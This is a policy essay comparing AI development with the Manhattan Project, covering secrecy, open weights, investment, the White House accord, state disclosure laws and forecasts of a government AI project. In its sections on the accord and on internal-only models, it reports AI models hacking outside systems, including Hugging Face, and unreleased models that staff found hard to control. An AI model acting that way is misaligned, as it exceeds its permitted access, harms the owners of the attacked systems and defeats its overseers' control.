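The rest is harder to explain away, because some of the best-known developers lost points. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. New indicators may explain the smaller changes, but some companies published less than before. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for its model, though it had done so a year earlier.

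IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it, and to let auditors see the data. The next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing more about what they buy. The five large American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

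The index is more useful to a regulator or a customer than to someone asking whether AI is an open science. Many of its points cover topics such as usage policies, energy use and economic effects, which would do little to help a rival build the same model. DeepSeek helped its competitors a great deal by releasing R1, yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 on the index.

### Missing sizes and missing code

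Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the release of training code, which is closer to what a rival would want. It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Epoch picks for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. Of the 102 models from 2025 with a known or presumed form of release, 81 came without their training code and four had fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

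Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and universities produced two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of the largest models.

These gaps can mislead forecasters. The largest reported models have stayed at about a trillion parameters for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the leading companies no longer report sizes. Estimates of the computing power used in training have kept rising, though they are less reliable than published figures. Epoch bases these estimates on a developer's hardware where it can, and otherwise compares a model's test scores with those of models whose computing power is known.

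Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes in theory. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues were able to find errors in DeepMind's scaling law because DeepMind had published a graph of its training runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4 in the same way, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed comparable details of its training runs.

### Company papers at conferences

Companies still publish research, but they account for a smaller share of papers at the main conferences than they did a few years ago. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading conferences for corporate funding. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

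Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) looked at authors' affiliations instead in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to read all 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked 160 of its readings by hand. The share of papers with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since. Both declines seem to have begun before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the race that followed can't be the only cause.

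The industry share can fall without companies publishing fewer papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers fell only if the industry share dropped by more than 45%. Gnewuch and Ruas add that companies may be publishing elsewhere, such as on preprint servers.

Industry's share of the most influential papers seems to have fallen more steeply. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 and only 6 of the 100 from 2024. But Google alone contributed to 7 of the 2024 papers, so the industry count must leave out companies' joint work with universities. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the ranking may change.

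Startups may publish even less than the big technology companies. In July 2026 John Ioannidis and co-authors posted a study on the preprint server bioRxiv titled *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. (A unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion.) But a company that rarely appears in journals or conferences can still publish a fair amount elsewhere. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral mostly release their work through their own channels.

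The large companies still publish research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Google and Microsoft had each produced more papers on foundation models than any university. Companies averaged 8.7 such papers each, and academic institutions averaged 7.9.

The papers that do appear are also much better documented than they used to be. Coakley and colleagues found that 11% of experimental papers shared code and used open data in 2014, against 64% in 2024. From this they estimate how many papers another team could reproduce. An earlier study had managed to reproduce 86% of papers with both code and data and 33% of those with data alone. In 2024 another 27% of papers had data alone, so the estimate is

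0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

compared with 28% in 2014. The two success rates come from only 22 papers, so the estimate is rough, but the increase in sharing doesn't depend on them.

Since 2018, company papers have often been better documented than purely academic ones, though over the whole decade the difference could be due to chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mostly academic-style work whose code no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, conference papers can become more open every year while commercially valuable research disappears from them. Breit's committee similarly kept sensitive fission research out of American journals in 1940.

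### What open weights reveal

Chinese developers are the main exception to the trend towards secrecy. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model discloses much of the information about V3 that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. V3 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule as for GPT-3, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In September 2025 DeepSeek also published the R1 method in *Nature*, after outside scientists reviewed it.

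Western companies still release weights too. Mistral released those of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which The Rundown AI described as an American alternative to the Chinese models. In a September 2026 ranking reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models took fifth to eighth place, behind four closed ones.

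Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can count them and see how the network is structured, so the developer can't hide the model's size. Outsiders can also study what happens inside the network as it works and run any test they like, including ones the developer never tried or chose not to report. None of this is possible with a closed model, which outsiders can only query through a service that the company controls and may change.

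The weights reveal much less about how the developer made them. DeepMind's Chinchilla and the middle-sized version of Meta's Llama 3 both have 70 billion weights, but DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and Meta on more than 15 trillion, so training Llama 3 took over ten times as much computing power. Outsiders know this because the companies disclosed it, and could not have learned it from the number of weights. They also cannot recover the full list of sources, the order in which the developer used them, or the experiments that failed.

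Undisclosed training data also makes test scores harder to trust, because a model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training text. Wan and colleagues found that no company, open or closed, adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Epoch found that open models lag further behind on private questions than on public ones, which is a reason to take the possibility of memorisation seriously.

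Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that providing one is possible when it released the weights, data and training code of a national model it had trained on public supercomputers.

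Companies have a legal reason not to disclose their training data, separate from competition and safety. A published list of sources would show copyright owners whom to sue, and Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. The Manhattan Project had no similar motive for secrecy. The legal motive could weaken if courts or legislatures decided what data developers may use, even if competition stayed as fierce.

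### Safety findings

Companies that don't disclose a model's size often publish a long account of its dangers, usually in a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits and test results. By late 2026 there were enough model cards for Free Systems' *Model Cards* to turn them into a set of trading cards, so that people could compare the companies' safety evidence and see what was missing.

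Wan and colleagues found that developers test their main models extensively but often explain the methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders examine a model before its release. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report how capable their models are but report inconsistently on safety and fairness.

The company also decides which results to include. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than GPT-4. The problems listed in a model card are therefore probably real, but the card is weak evidence that the model has no others.

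### How open each kind of information is

The claim that AI, unlike atomic bomb research, is an open science was largely true when Martin and Halina wrote in 2019. In late 2026, the basic ideas are open, and so are the weights of models slightly behind the leaders, but the methods the leading companies use to build their best systems are not. What these companies disclose now somewhat resembles the Smyth Report, which left out implosion.

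| Kind of information | Leading closed developers | Leading open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic methods | Older ones public; new ones often late or secret | Often described in papers |
| Training recipes | Mostly secret | Partly described; full training code rare |
| Training data | Secret apart from general descriptions | Amount sometimes public; sources mostly secret |
| Weights | Secret | Public |
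| Safety findings | Long reports, but the company chooses the contents | Often brief, but outsiders can run their own tests |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Mostly secret, apart from what companies choose to announce or the law requires | Mostly secret until release |

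## One government project or many competing companies

AI developers own their work, so they can decide what to publish. The US Army owned the Manhattan Project, and one general decided what its scientists could tell each other. This chain of command was at least as unusual as the project's budget and urgency, which are what people usually have in mind when they call for a "Manhattan Project for AI".

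### How the Manhattan Project was organised

General Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and the government gave it a high priority for scarce wartime materials. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory under him. Groves let people learn only what their own jobs required, and most of the workforce did not know what they were making.

Having a single command helped the army combine its methods of separating uranium, which had started as alternatives. Late in the war, as Ord recounts, the project's managers realised that each method worked best at a different level of purity, so they fed the output of one plant into the next, which greatly increased efficiency. Rival companies that hid their methods from each other would have struggled to do this.

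The programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. Research took a small share:

| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mostly plants for separating uranium-235 | 60% |
| Hanford, where reactors made plutonium | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training their crews | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
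| Heavy water plants | 1% |

About two-thirds of the money went on building the facilities and one-third on running them. The total was about 0.75% of a year's US gross domestic product (GDP), and 51% of it fell in 1944, so spending peaked at about 0.51 × 0.75%, or 0.4% of GDP. (Elsewhere in the same paper Ord gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP, which is eight times too low.)

In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in every 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and many left, so around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. The project was still modest by the standards of the war, costing in total as much as nine days of American war spending and less than a third of what the country spent on tanks.

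### A poor model for science

By 2013 people were calling for a new Manhattan Project nearly every week, for purposes that included cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, objected that most of these people had forgotten what the original was like. They treated it as a triumph of science, although about 80% of the money went to the production sites. They also made their calls in public, whereas in 1943 the project's security staff would have visited anyone who publicly called for an American atomic bomb.

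Wellerstein mainly criticizes what secrecy did to the project. Congress could not question the budget, because Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds and officials turned inquiring congressmen away. The cost rose to several times Vannevar Bush's early estimate without public debate. Scientists had originally asked for a bomb to deter a German one, but the planners came to assume that they would use it whether or not the enemy had one, and the target moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people discussed wartime policy for the bomb, and the United States finished the war with no coherent plan for atomic energy.

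A secret crash programme can achieve its aim, and the atomic bomb was built on time. The objection is that people outside such a programme find it very hard to change its aim or stop it. Wellerstein would accept another one only in the face of a threat comparable to a Nazi bomb. For ordinary science, he suggests considering the model of the Human Genome Project, on which government laboratories, universities and companies worked together.

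### Experts in one place

Two of Martin and Halina's five objections concern theory and goals. The other three concern people, money and fear, and AI has changed enough since 2019 to test all of them.

Martin and Halina argued that the atomic bomb depended on a rare concentration of talent. Refugees from Central Europe joined a new generation of American physicists, and the war let the government put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one goal. They wrote that AI researchers work for companies that respond to profit, and that no modern government could take them from their jobs and isolate them in a remote laboratory.

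This objection has held up well. American AI researchers are divided among several frontier developers that compete for them, and Chinese companies employ many others.

It is less clear that a government could fix this by decree. Ord attributes America's wartime supply of physicists partly to Hitler, who drove Jewish scientists out of Europe, and partly to a network of well-funded universities that had existed for years. Both causes predated the crash programme. The National Interest's opinion piece *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) makes a similar point about current policy, arguing that talent and steady research funding were the real lessons of the 1940s and that China is the country applying them.

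### More money than the bomb

Martin and Halina's funding objection was the most specific of the five, but it is now out of date. They estimated that the bomb cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and thought that only a wealthy state could spend that much on one technical project, probably only in wartime. In 1993, Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, when its cost reached $12 billion. They expected that AI might attract investment on the bomb's scale "worldwide over the course of several decades".

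In 2026 five American companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported from their financial results. To compare that with the bomb, both figures have to be in the same money. Ord converts the $1.83 billion to about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Prices have risen by somewhat more than a third since then, which makes it roughly $41 billion today. So

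$828 billion ÷ $41 billion ≈ 20

and the companies were due to spend the price of the whole bomb programme twenty times over in one year.

As a share of the economy the gap is smaller but still large. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, equate 0.4% of US GDP with about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, GDP was growing at an annual rate of 6.2% before inflation in the third quarter. A figure of about $32 trillion for 2026 is therefore reasonable, and

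$828 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.6%

or more than six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

| | Planned spending, 2026 | Multiple of the bomb's total cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 5.4 | 0.69% |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | 5.0 | 0.64% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 4.1 | 0.53% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 3.5 | 0.45% |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion | 2.1 | 0.28% |
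| All five | up to $828 billion | 20 | 2.6% |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | | 0.5 | 0.4% |

These totals overstate what the companies spend on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets, and many of the new computers will run ordinary services for customers. Some of the spending is outside the United States. But the conclusion holds even after a large correction, since a sixth of the total would still exceed 0.4% of GDP.

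A different count also puts current investment well above the bomb's peak share of GDP, even without software. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) put American investment in data centres, computers and software early in the year at over $1 trillion annually, or about 3.5% of GDP. Three-quarters of that was software, much of it unrelated to AI. Buildings and computers alone came to about $312 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP.

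*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of the companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, which works out at the cost of one Manhattan Project every 18 days.

But the United States spent far more on nuclear weapons after it built the first bomb. Brookings, a research institute, estimated that the country's nuclear arms race cost about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars from 1940 to 1996, or roughly $11.6 trillion in today's dollars. At their 2026 rate of spending, the five companies would take 14 years to spend that much.

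Martin and Halina were wrong about where the money could come from, but private funding carries a risk that Groves never faced. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending. Roosevelt needed no one's approval to keep paying for a bomb that had not yet worked, but a company whose investors lose faith may have to cut back within months, even if its researchers find the work promising.

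### What pooling would add

Spending of $828 billion split among five companies is not equivalent to one project with that budget, because the companies pay separately for many of the same experiments, keep the results from each other and buy chips for five sets of training runs.

Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private companies' chips and other resources, and whose spending on computing reaches the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At Apollo's share, 0.8% of GDP or $244 billion a year, they estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the largest run at the time of writing, and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

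About half of the gain comes from pooling alone. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much computing power, even with no new money. The trend they used for comparison has training runs growing fourfold a year, so that increase is worth

log 4 ÷ log 4 = 1.0 year, to log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.2 years

A year is a real advantage in a field where rivals follow within months, but it is much less than most people would expect from putting an entire industry under one command. Meanwhile, companies have supplied the money without the government. Their planned spending for 2026 is more than three times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho imagined, although it covers much besides training chips.

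The estimate leaves out other effects of pooling. A single project could share its methods, as the uranium plants did, but one mistake could also set everyone back. When the head of the American uranium committee filed the British findings away, there was no competing American programme to pursue them. If one AI company ignores a good idea today, its rivals may try it.

Some delays would remain however well a government organised the work. Berg and Ho note that developers have to run a sequence of smaller trials before a very large training run, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence much. Electricity would also be a constraint, since their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. US law lets the government give chosen projects priority for power and equipment, as it did for Groves, and companies can't buy that priority. Microsoft had plenty of money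 in October 2026, yet it cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

### Fear of a rival

Fear of Hitler drove the scientists at Los Alamos, and Martin and Halina's last objection was that nothing about AI inspired a comparable fear. That was fair in 2019, but by 2026 American officials routinely described a race with China, and some developers described a danger to everyone. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

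People in AI are now afraid too, but their fears can lead to opposite responses. A physicist who feared a German bomb in 1942 had one obvious response, which was to build an American one first. Fear of Chinese AI may make people want to go faster, but fear of AI itself may make them want to slow down, and many people in the industry have both fears.

The wartime fear of a German bomb was also mistaken. Germany had good physicists and a head start, so the Allies could not safely assume that it would waste these advantages. But in June 1942, three months before Groves took over, the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the men and materials. The Americans spent nearly all of their $1.83 billion after that decision. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los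 Alamos, learned late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of these missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most of the US bomber fleet on the ground. American planners hurried to build their own. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four, against about forty American ones. The estimate was so secret that many people who had worried about the "missile gap" for years were not allowed to see it. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the worried analysts at RAND, later wrote that the fear "was based on illusion".

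Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb after the war, and it took four. The bomb and the missile gap show how readily capable people will join a race without checking whether it is real, though they don't show that races are always imaginary.

It is easier to check on a rival's progress in AI than it was with the bomb. Anyone can download the best Chinese models and test them, and on most tests they are months behind the American leaders, so China clearly has strong developers. But Apricitas called the investment boom "almost uniquely American" in early 2026. The nearest competitor was China, where investment in software and information technology had grown by 20% in a year from a much lower base. A country can follow closely without running a crash programme of its own, especially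 if it can learn from its rival's models. Anyone who wants to justify an American crash programme by pointing to a Chinese one therefore needs more evidence than good scores on Chinese models.

### Calls for a state project

In 2024, the US-China Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program", but the proposal did not create one. The commission advises Congress and has no laboratory or power to fund one.

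In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). He was visiting Oak Ridge, where the wartime plants had separated uranium. Companies had already begun and paid for the AI race. The Energy Department posted on social media that AI "is the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States "WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

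The Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project, had more substance. An executive order of November 2025 required the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers could train AI models for science and automate parts of their experiments. But the programme doesn't put the leading companies' chips or researchers under federal command, and it aims to speed up science in general rather than to build a single device.

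The United States in 2026 has one of Berg and Ho's three features. AI spending as a share of GDP has passed the Manhattan Project's, but the government did not start most of the work, and nobody has consolidated the companies.

### What the White House accord leaves to companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord followed a series of safety failures, including AI models that hacked outside systems. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

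The accord has no legal force, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies still decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. The text refers to possible future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify their content. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

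The government has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or played down, but one whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as do testers who depend on a developer for early access to its models.

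Under the accord, officials can only complain if they think a company has broken a promise. They have much less power than Groves had over the Manhattan Project, where he could cancel a plant, move a scientist or forbid a conversation.

### Chief executives and their investors

Leaving AI development to private companies does not necessarily spread power widely. Gibbons, writing in the same week as the accord, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Any harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it, but one person can still make a decision that affects millions. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful for drawing attention to this, though she thinks such comparisons are generally steering AI policy off course. She also wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced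 AI, whereas a crash programme would give it less.

The historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison because it makes AI look more dignified than it is. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a Financial Times column that appeared in Arabic, Tooze (2026) argues that the bomb was a model of state industrial policy and opened an age of government-funded research at large universities. AI, he writes, grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it out of their own profits, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive.

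Tooze argues that this affects how people hear warnings. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic speak of existential risk and ask for regulation, listeners suspect them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly. That suspicion could be wrong in any given case, but nobody had reason to suspect Oppenheimer of talking up the bomb's power in order to raise money, because he had no financial stake in it.

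Tooze's strongest argument is the financial one, which the companies' cash flow supports. He also suggests that the comparison is misleading because early atomic bombs could destroy only cities, and the threat to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. This is less persuasive, since one could reply that AI is now at the stage of those early bombs.

### The electrical grid

Martin and Halina preferred the electrical grid as a comparison. As the grid developed, people disagreed a good deal about what form it should take and who should control it. It joined existing systems gradually, its effects were widespread but diffuse, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Martin and Halina admitted that the comparison lacks flair, but thought the discussion would benefit from being a little more mundane.

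The electricity grid was organised more like AI research than the atomic bomb project was. It had many investors, customers from early on and no fixed end point, and governments became involved late, regulating the work rather than directing it. The grid comparison also draws attention to questions that the bomb comparison obscures, such as who gets access, at what price, and what happens when a supplier that everyone depends on fails.

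The comparison with electricity fits less well in other ways. Apricitas estimates that AI investment is already a larger share of the American economy than electricity investment was at its peak. Electricity suppliers also tended towards local monopoly because a second set of wires would be wasteful, which gave regulators a fairly obvious company to regulate, whereas AI developers can sell to the same customers from anywhere. Better AI systems may also help to design their successors or break into other people's computers, which nobody expected of power stations.

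Martin and Halina conceded that AI development resembles the Manhattan Project in one way. Producing a technology is only part of success, and the people who produce it may have little say in how others use it. In June 1945 a group of Chicago physicists warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would bring an arms race and urged the government not to use it as a weapon, but the government did. Some AI researchers run the companies, which ought to give them more influence. But according to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

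## Whether the differences from earlier projects will last

OpenAI and Anthropic now have models that some of their staff think nobody outside the companies should use. In an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. If the companies kept their best models to themselves, AI research would look much more like Los Alamos than it did a few years ago.

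### Models for internal use only

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model to themselves. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, pointed out that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do their work, the company may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling access to it. The leading company could then extend its lead while revealing less to outsiders.

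The need for money pushes in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. A company spending that much has to sell something, though it could sell weaker models, or finished products that run on a model customers can't access directly.

Even secret models aren't very secret, because people can learn what they can do from news of their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. News of such a proof reveals the model's abilities, much as Hiroshima showed Stalin that a bomb would work.

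A model can also do harm without being released. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A year earlier, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) called private development inside companies a serious threat to society.

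### Disclosure laws and open weights

California requires large developers to disclose some of what they know about their models' dangers, and New York and Illinois will do so from 2027. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

| State and law | In force from | What large developers must do |
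|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so most companies will care less about the fine than about the embarrassment.

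A law that covered only public releases would not apply to models kept inside the company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public release or sale, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. California's law partly covers internal use, since it requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

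None of the three laws requires a company to publish a training method or release weights. Through these laws, the public and officials can learn about the dangers in a way that nobody outside the Manhattan Project could, while companies remain free to keep the science as secret as they like.

Whether firms release their weights depends more on business than on law. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less income from closed models to protect. Some of them also make money indirectly, through cloud computing and advertising. A firm that rents out computers can give a model away and charge people to run it, which may help explain why Amazon released Ergo. These reasons would weaken if one of the firms took the lead, or if its government decided that weights were a military secret.

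Outsiders could see a shift toward secrecy coming if the gap between open and closed models widened, a leading Chinese developer withheld its best model, or companies announced more and more results from systems that nobody else can use. The shift could happen quickly, as it did in 1940, when American physicists went from open publication to near-complete censorship within weeks.

The history of the bomb would then be a better guide to the mistakes people make when working in secret. Without downloadable Chinese models to test, American officials would have to rely more on intelligence estimates, like those that overstated the Soviet missile force. But secrecy alone would not give AI developers the long leads of the nuclear age, because those came mostly from the time rivals needed to build reactors and chemical plants.

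### Forecasts of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting that the United States would lock down its AI laboratories and take charge of them. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, though perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

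Another of the essays, *The Project*, predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that a government AGI project will exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. It also predicts that the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect them to become government employees, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. He argues that a private company can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world.

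*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 the company withholds a new model from the public, and only a small circle of staff and officials knows what the model can do. In February, presidential advisers discuss nationalising the company but decide to wait, and China steals the model's weights. By summer the staff need security clearances, and the company has fired some employees sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will talk. Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only external deployment.

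Some of these forecasts have now come due:

| Forecast | Source | Expected | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key American breakthroughs leak to China | Situational Awareness | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chinese firms caught up within months, but how much they owed to leaks is unclear |
| Open models lag by a couple of years | Situational Awareness | As AGI approaches | They lag by months |
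| US government project under way | Situational Awareness | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not started |
| Leading US company is 3–9 months ahead of the rest | *AI 2027* | Late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | No public sign; its companies still release rival models |
| Only a small circle knows about the best model | *AI 2027* | January 2027 | Strong models stay internal, but staff talk to reporters |

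The figure of 0–2 months comes from the forecasters' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before OpenBrain starts withholding its model. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months would take about 32 (21/0.65), which moves the event to December 2027. But Anthropic and OpenAI staff were already arguing about internal-only models in November 2026, so secrecy seems to be developing faster than the measured pace. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

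*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of Aschenbrenner's forecasts in the middle of the year and judged only one wrong, the forecast about open models, because they were only 3 to 6 months behind closed ones. The grader thought this weakened the case for a race, since securing the weights delays rivals but doesn't stop them from gaining the same ability. A reader objected that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent. Who is right depends on what a country could do with a six-month lead, which nobody has tested.

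The US government now works more closely with AI companies but has not merged them. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a formal effort to get the national laboratories working with frontier developers. The September 2026 accord looks more like the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 than the merger Aschenbrenner predicted. In April, Anthropic was even fighting the government in court.

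Political pressure is growing, but not all of it favours a state project. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for public ownership. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would prefer a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026). Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that governments would face intense pressure to step in once AI mastered hacking. He expected them to restrict open models but stop short of full nationalisation. AI did become very good at hacking in 2026, but Mistral and Amazon were still releasing model weights that autumn and winter.

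The lack of a project so far is weak evidence that there won't be one by 2028. As Aschenbrenner points out, the American uranium committee gave Fermi only $6,000 at first, and the full effort began more than two years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Early signs of one would include money from Congress for a shared computing site, an order that companies pool their chips, and security clearances for ordinary researchers. Epoch AI archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements every day, so anyone could count how many require a clearance.

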